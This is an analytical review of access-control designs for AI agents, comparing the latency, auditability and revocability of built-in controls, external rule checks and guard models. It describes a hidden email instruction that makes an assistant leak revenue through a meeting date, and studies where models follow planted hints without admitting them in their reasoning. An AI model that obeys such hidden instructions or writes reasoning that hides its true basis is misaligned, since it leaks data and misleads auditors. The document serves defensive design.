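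Google DeepMind has used probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted language model and cost less than 1/10,000 as much to run. They also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and the language model for cases where the probe's score fell between two thresholds. When the language model handled 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone.

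Anthropic has developed a similar system for detecting requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a probe to screen every conversation, then a probe combined with a language model to examine the suspicious ones. This took 40 times less computation than using a language model for every conversation, and the system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. An earlier version added 23% to the computation needed to run the main model, and the researchers put the addition from using a language model for every conversation at about 1.5 times that. The new system may therefore add only about 1%, although the comparison is rough because the main models differed.

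These detectors look for dangerous content, not missing permissions. Permissions depend on combinations of role and request, which a linear probe may be unable to detect. The small neural networks that Kramár and colleagues also tested as probes could in principle learn these combinations. However, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which is a serious drawback for agents that read many files. Only whoever runs the main model can install a probe, so a company that rents its model would depend on the provider to do so.

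### What adds to the delay

The total time for a task is roughly

$$T = T_0 + n\,c + \frac{w}{v}$$

where T₀ is the time without access control, n is the number of checks, c is the time per check, w is the number of extra tokens that the main model writes, and v is its speed in tokens per second.

Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls of 2 seconds each, or 40 seconds in all. The table uses assumed values for each kind of check.

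| Check on each call | Added time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron updates merged into the weights | 0 s | 40 s |
| External rule check, 5 milliseconds | 0.1 s | 40.1 s |
| External checking model, 1 second | 20 s | 60 s |
| Main model writes 80 extra tokens at 50 per second | 32 s | 72 s |

The last row is roughly the delay Chain-of-Authorization would add, since the written check in the address-book example is about 80 tokens long. It is the slowest design in the table, even though it is a form of built-in control. A faster model would change the order, because at 200 tokens per second the written checks would add 8 seconds. If fixed rules approved half of the calls, the way Claude Code's rules approve file reads, the external checking model would judge only the other half and add 10 seconds instead of 20.

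A check can also run while the model is still writing its answer. One of Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers examines the text in batches as the main model produces it. But a tool call has to wait for the check to finish, because the agent may not be able to undo the call.

### Measured delays of external checks

Sharma and Grossman give no timings for AC4A, and Luo and colleagues give none for AgentGuard, but other groups have timed similar rule checks. Evaluating the rules took an average of 0.2 milliseconds in *AgentWall* (2026). Complete systems take longer because they also pass the call between programs and record the decision. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, including 6.8 for evaluating the policy.

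Shaw reported median times of 39.5 milliseconds for a check in the agent's own code, 43.9 for the hook, 54.7 for the network proxy and 91.8 for the gateway. These times include writing an audit record. In *CATP* (2026), a local check with an audit record added about 85 milliseconds per call in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

These delays are longer than the 5 milliseconds assumed above, but small compared with the model's own time. Even at Shaw's slowest figure, 20 calls would add 1.8 seconds to the 40-second task. Shaw used a single laptop, and a busy company server might be slower, but each check would have to take more than ten times as long to reach one second. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system, slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% with 32 rules active, while a single turn of a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds. A rule check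 can also save time by stopping a forbidden request early, as it did in Klisura and colleagues' simulation.

External checks become slow when they need a language model. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, raised the average time for harmless tasks from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0, or about 6 seconds for each extra call. *ToolFence* (2026) avoids many such calls by approving any tool call that fits an existing plan and sending only the others to a model. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, it raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

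CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on the same tasks, almost 13 times as long as the undefended agent, mainly because it repeatedly generates code. In the Agent-Sentry tests, CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per task and Progent took 4.3. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), Progent took about 1.2 times as long as an undefended agent, while two other defences took 3.7 and 7.3 times as long.

The number of tokens CaMeL generates depends heavily on the task. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 on 17 computer-use tasks, because the planning model had to write long plans covering many possible states of the screen.

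Anthropic says auto mode uses few extra tokens per call. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that there may be a small effect on latency but doesn't give a figure in seconds.

### Measured delays of built-in control

NeST's merged neuron updates add no time, but changing hidden states while the model runs does add time. With the offset form of PERMIT, Sun and colleagues measured 2.33 seconds per answer for Llama and 2.43 for Qwen. That was only 0.01 and 0.14 seconds more than with the policy in the prompt, which also takes time to process. Compared with a model that has no access control, PERMIT added 0.08 and 0.30 seconds, from about as much as Shaw's slowest rule check to three times as much. ControlNet added 0.75 and 0.80 seconds.

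Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC) is slower than prompting alone. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it took 10 to 25% longer than a plain prompt, or 0.9 to 1.9 seconds more per answer. It took 23 to 69% longer than a prompt that states the policy. In two of the three models, the policy prompt produced faster responses than the plain one, perhaps because the answers were shorter.

The next table puts the main results together. A task can include several calls and answers, so the units matter.

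| Design | Where the check sits | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| NeST | In the weights | None |
| PERMIT, offset form | In the hidden states | 0.08–0.30 s per answer |
| AAAC | In the hidden states | 0.9–1.9 s per answer |
| Shaw's rule checks | Outside | 0.04–0.09 s per call |
| ToolFence | Outside, with a model for some calls | 4.0 s per task |
| AgentSentry | Outside, with extra model calls | 20.9 s per task |
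| CaMeL, in ToolFence's tests | Outside, with a model writing code | 75.4 s per task |

### Can only built-in control be fast?

The measurements contradict the claim that checks outside the model are slower. When a company can write its policy as rules about tools, files and dates, an external program can check a call in less than a tenth of a second. Speed depends more on whether the check is a short program or generated text than on whether it runs inside the model. CaMeL is an external check and is slow, and Chain-of-Authorization also has to generate text, although it is built into the model.

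NeST's zero delay doesn't show that external checks are slower either, because NeST doesn't distinguish between users. A built-in design that distinguishes between them still needs to get their roles from the login system, and that lookup is itself a small external check.

The position paper's case is stronger when permission depends on the purpose of a request. A separate language model has to read the conversation before it can judge the purpose, whereas the main model has already read it. Built-in control could save that time if the main model could decide reliably without writing out its reasoning. So far, the results aren't encouraging. Almheiri and colleagues trained models to answer or refuse directly, and those models allowed many forbidden requests.

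External checks can also avoid much of this delay. A guard model that answers with a single token doesn't generate any reasoning, and a probe doesn't have to process the conversation again. No experiment has compared the speed of a built-in design with that of either check on purpose-dependent permissions.

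## Which design can be audited and changed?

A fast and accurate check is of limited use to a company that can't show afterwards why its agent released a file, or can't withdraw a permission when someone changes jobs. In the position paper, Li, Huang and colleagues concede that a separate module is easier to audit. Computer security has had a standard for judging such mechanisms since 1972, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

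- The system invokes it on every access, so no path leads around it.
- The people and programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third, nobody can be sure that the mechanism works correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder use "certify" to mean checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. Failed attempts to break in aren't enough to certify a mechanism, because they show only that the testers didn't find a way in. Auditors of a fine-tuned model usually have only this kind of evidence.

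Their tests can still put a limit on the error rate for requests like those tested. To show with 95% confidence that a model permits less than a fraction p of forbidden requests, an auditor needs n requests without a single false permit, where

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.001, n is about 3,000, so testing each of twenty roles separately would take 60,000 requests. Running them takes little compute, but somebody has to determine the right decision for each one, and an attacker will look for requests unlike those in the test.

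### Six designs and three requirements

| Design | Always invoked | Safe from tampering through prompts | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| External rule check | Yes, if every call passes through it | Yes | Yes |
| External checking model | Yes, on the same condition | Partly | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Not guaranteed | No | No |
| Hidden-state steering | Yes, if the server always applies it | Partly | Only the formula |
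| Neuron updates | Not guaranteed | No | No |
| Switchable parts | Yes, for the restricted part | Yes | The switch, but not the part |

Fine-tuned weights don't meet the first requirement. They take part in every answer, but that doesn't guarantee that the model checks permissions, and even when it writes out a check, its answer can contradict the result. The weights also can't control access that bypasses the model, such as another program opening the salary database directly.

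*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an external monitor, ARM, built to meet all three requirements. The agent can reach its tools only through ARM. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent can't edit the rules, and it checks each call in four deterministic layers, any of which can deny the call. *Agenra* (2026) goes further on the third requirement. The core of its monitor is written in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and its developers proved properties of the functions that run in the live system.

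Even with a proved core, Agenra's developers have to trust the descriptions of data sources, the behaviour of external tools and the code that passes calls to the core. *Tether* (2026), another monitor with a policy engine verified in Lean, addresses a related weakness in earlier monitors, which assume that a tool call shows what it will access. That assumption is reasonable for a calendar tool, but a terminal command that runs a script may open the salary file without naming it.

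Another problem with a checking model is that it reads text an attacker may have influenced. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that moving the check out of the prompt is necessary but not sufficient, because a separate model still receives text that the agent controls. Even Claude Code's guard model receives such text, since it reads the agent's tool calls.

### What an auditor can inspect

Suppose the agent refused to give Bob, the junior analyst, the client list on Tuesday but released it on Wednesday. With an external rule check, the log can identify the rule, inputs and decision for each request. An auditor can then apply the rule to the recorded inputs and see whether the results match the recorded decisions. ARM links its log entries with hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents, so altering an old entry would break the chain. If the decision changed because an administrator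 gave Bob a new role on Tuesday night, the log can't show whether that was a mistake. *Agenra* checks that a required approval exists and uses it up, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

A checking model's log can contain the text it read, its decision and any reasoning it wrote. But rerunning the request may give a different result if the provider has since updated the model.

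Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC) would leave a distance score for each request. If it refused requests scoring above 6.5, Bob might be refused on Tuesday with a score of 7.2 and allowed on Wednesday with 5.9. An auditor with the model, the anchors and the exact inputs could recompute both scores and establish that Tuesday's request produced a more unusual hidden state, but not which permission Bob lacked. The difference in scores might come entirely from his wording.

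Neuron updates leave a list of changed neurons, which shows where the developer changed the model but not which rule the change implements. Suppose one company trains neuron 512 to help refuse junior analysts, and another trains the same neuron to help refuse contractors. The first adds (0.3, −0.1) to two of the neuron's incoming weights, and the second adds (−0.2, 0.4). Both lists contain only "neuron 512". The added numbers differ, but nobody can read a role or a file name from them, because their effect depends on the hidden states that reach the neuron and on what later layers do with its output.

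With switchable parts, the auditor can examine a record of which parts ran. This is better evidence than comparing answers, because running the same calculations in different batches can produce small numerical differences that change the text. In Huang and Singh's tests, answers given without permission differed from the original model's on 99 of 100 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 100 in another, although no private expert ran. But the record doesn't show whether the public experts repeated a client's name from a retrieved document. Huang and Singh also warn that these records can expose sensitive details of the policy, so they need access controls too.

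### Can a written check serve as a record?

Li, Liu and colleagues present Chain-of-Authorization as a form of auditing, because the model writes out its permission check before it responds. For Bob's two requests, the record might show "mismatch" on Tuesday and "match" on Wednesday. That would explain why the model handled the requests differently only if the written check determined what it did.

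Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether ordinary written reasoning has this effect. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, made one step false, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the written steps determined the answer, the error should usually have made it wrong. It did in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU (academic questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning tasks). The last figure may be too high, because human annotators disagreed with the label in 40% of one sample of those cases.

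Task difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error carried through to the answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate for school mathematics. Comparing two short lists of labels is easy, so these results suggest a model might reach its decision regardless of what it has written.

Chain-of-Authorization is a partial exception, since inserting contradictions into its check made the model refuse permitted requests. But Li, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a false "match" can make the model answer a forbidden request, which is what an auditor would most want to know after a leak.

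Written reasoning can also leave out the cause of a decision. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the runs with written hints, the model switched to the hinted answer. According to a model that judged the reasoning, it acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. In the remaining runs, about 3,100, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. A different classifier put the overall rate at 82.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain. The hints were also more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

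The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that presented the answer as stolen from an answer key, but only 53.9% of those that attributed it to a Stanford professor and 35.5% of those that presented it as the model's own earlier answer. Bob's most natural arguments, such as "my manager has approved this" or "you showed me this last week", resemble the last two types. If such a claim swayed the model, the model might not mention it in its written check.

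An auditor would also need the reasoning itself, because in a rougher keyword search Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers.

Written reasoning can also mislead without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and reports reasoning that omits important parts of a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that write a mistaken step and then correct it without saying so. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Some permission checks may meet this condition, since removing the written reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less accurate in Klisura and colleagues' database experiment.

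An auditor can verify part of a written check without trusting it. Software can compare the user's labels in the check with those from the login system, then recompute whether they cover what the request needs. But the same software could have run beforehand and blocked a false permit. Software can't recompute the model's judgement about which label a question needs, such as whether a question about poisons belongs to chemistry or biology. A person or another model would have to judge that again.

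### Access ends at 14:00

Carol works in human resources and uses the agent to prepare salary reviews. At 14:00 she moves to another project and loses access to salary records, but keeps her other permissions. The policy stays the same. The table's entries are inferences from how each design works, because none of the experiments described so far timed such a change.

| Design | What must change | When it takes effect | What to test again |
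|---|---|---|---|
| External rule check | A row in the permissions database | Carol's next call | Whether the check uses the new row |
| External checking model | The same row, if it supplies her role to the model | Her next check | A sample of her requests |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Her labels in the system prompt | The next request with the new prompt | Refusals with her remaining labels |
| Policy trained into the weights | Her role in the prompt, or the weights if no existing role fits | Her next request, or after retraining | Her new role, or every role after retraining |
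| AAAC or PERMIT | The anchor or matrix that the software selects | Her next request, if a suitable one exists | Leaks and over-refusals with the new setting |
| NeST's merged neuron updates | A role in the prompt or some other control | Depends on that control | That control |
| Switchable part | The login data that switch the part on | Her next request | Whether the part still runs for her |

A change to the database row takes effect at once only if no part of the system still uses an old copy. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company-wide security system in which AI prepares information about staff and documents in advance, because doing so during a request would take too long. If such a system updated Carol's record only once an hour, she might keep her access until almost 15:00.

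Hidden-state steering and separate adapters can also switch quickly, but only to settings that already exist. If no anchor fits Carol's remaining permissions, the developer has to run sample questions to create one. With PERMIT, the developer would have to train a new matrix. If the company had trained a single adapter for Carol's combination of domains, it would have to replace it with an existing or newly trained adapter that doesn't cover salaries. Until the replacement is ready, the company can protect the records by giving her a more restrictive setting.

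A conversation that Carol opened at 13:50 is a problem for almost every design. The agent may already have salary records in its context and can repeat them at 14:05 without another tool call, so an external check on tool calls wouldn't stop it. New labels might make a Chain-of-Authorization model refuse, but its tests didn't include permissions that change during a conversation. The safest response is to end the conversation and discard any stored results, which Huang and Singh's software already refuses to reuse under a different permission. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma for files in use. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting off access immediately may disrupt the work.

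### When the policy itself changes

Suppose the company decides that HR assistants may see salary ranges but no longer exact salaries. With an external rule check, an administrator edits the rule and tests it. A solver can also compare the old and new rules, as Progent does, to find anything the new rule allows that the old one didn't. If the records contain only exact salaries, somebody has to write software that converts them to ranges.

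If a model reads the policy in its prompt, the company can supply an updated policy with the next request. The company still has to test whether the model follows the new policy, since Klisura and colleagues' fine-tuned models made many more errors on unfamiliar databases. Chain-of-Authorization can handle a policy change that only moves an existing label from one document to another. It can only answer fully or refuse, so teaching it to give a range instead of an exact figure would require new training examples.

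If the policy is in the weights, the developer has to retrain the model to change it, then test every role again. Training for one purpose can disturb other behaviour, as when medical and financial fine-tuning made models easier to attack. PERMIT might avoid much of this, because a developer could train a new matrix for HR assistants while keeping the shared directions and all other matrices fixed. Other users' answers would then stay the same, so the tests could focus on HR assistants.

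If a switchable part of the model has learned exact salaries, it can't be used to give HR assistants only salary ranges. Leaving it on exposes the exact salaries, and switching it off also removes anything else the assistants used it for. The company would have to train a separate part on ranges or let an external program supply them.

### The case for deterministic enforcement

Training a model on company documents can undermine access control even if a program checks every document and tool call. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) argues that only deterministic enforcement can reliably prevent this. In one of its examples, a company fine-tunes a model on HR data, including compensation policies, and lets an employee outside HR use it. The employee may learn the policies from the model's answers, even if the model never repeats a document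 word for word.

The Microsoft researchers consider other defences inadequate because they only reduce the probability of a leak. A filter can detect salary figures in an answer, but not whether the answer came from training data the user isn't allowed to see. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, is also a poor fit because a pay policy may affect hundreds of related records. Protecting all of them together would make the model much less useful.

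They therefore propose a strict rule. If D is the set of sensitive documents used to fine-tune a model and A(u) is the set that user u may open, then u may use the model only if

$$D \subseteq A(u)$$

At 14:00, Carol would lose access to any model trained on salary records. Nobody would need to test whether the model still reveals salaries to her, but she would need another model for any other HR work it helped her with.

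A company then has to decide which models are worth training. Suppose Alice, the senior manager, may read documents 1, 2 and 3, Carol documents 1 and 2, and Bob only document 1. A model for all three people can learn from one document, a model for Alice and Carol from two, and a model for Alice alone from three. One of Bhatt and colleagues' methods multiplies the number of users by the number of documents and chooses the model with the largest product. The products here are 3, 4 and 3, so it would choose the model for Alice and Carol. Finding the best model is computationally hard in a large company, so they use a shortcut that tries each distinct access list. Microsoft offers an initial version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data.

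A "participant-aware" system checks the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction, including those who will receive the result. Suppose Bob emails Alice to arrange a meeting and includes a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It finds revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob. A check on Alice's permissions alone would not prevent this, because she is allowed to see the revenue. Bhatt and colleagues would let the assistant use only documents that both Alice and Bob are allowed to open, unless Alice explicitly agrees to an exception.

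The system never gives the model the forbidden material, which is a strong argument against relying on a trained refusal to protect documents. The guarantee still depends on accurate access lists. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing lists and detecting incorrect ones to future work, so they don't fully settle Carol's case. The rule is also stricter than what the position paper proposed. Bob couldn't get even a redacted overview of the quarterly report if the model had to read the full report to write the overview. The company would have to prepare a version that he may open.

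### Rules that nobody can write in advance

Li, Huang and colleagues argue that static permissions can't capture the social context that makes a disclosure appropriate. For example, everyone in a planning meeting might have permission to read a colleague's sick-leave record, but it could still be wrong for the agent to mention it there. A company could write a rule against mentioning health records in planning meetings, but it couldn't anticipate every such case.

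They call for new policy languages that can express ideas such as "conditionally permitted" or "trust-based", and expect these languages to use probabilities. Probabilities would make audits harder. If a rule allows a disclosure when the system estimates at least an 80% probability that the disclosure is appropriate, an auditor can confirm that the system applied the threshold, but not that its estimate was justified.

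*Kairos* (2026) makes a similar point about actions. Whether an action is authorised can depend on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that must allow or refuse immediately will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Kairos can hold an action's effects in a staging area and decide later whether to release them. This suits an email or a file change better than an answer that someone is waiting for in a meeting.

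These arguments show that written permissions can't settle every case, but that doesn't mean the main model's weights should settle the rest. A separate model or a person can judge the context, and a fixed rule can require that judgement before anything leaves the system. An auditor could then find out who or what made the decision and what information it was based on, but couldn't prove that the decision was right.

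*Beyond Zero* offers a way to extend the rules by storing some of the context as facts, such as a person's job, seniority and connection to a project. Administrators could inspect and correct these facts but would have to prepare them before the request. A change of topic mid-meeting would still need a judgement at the time.
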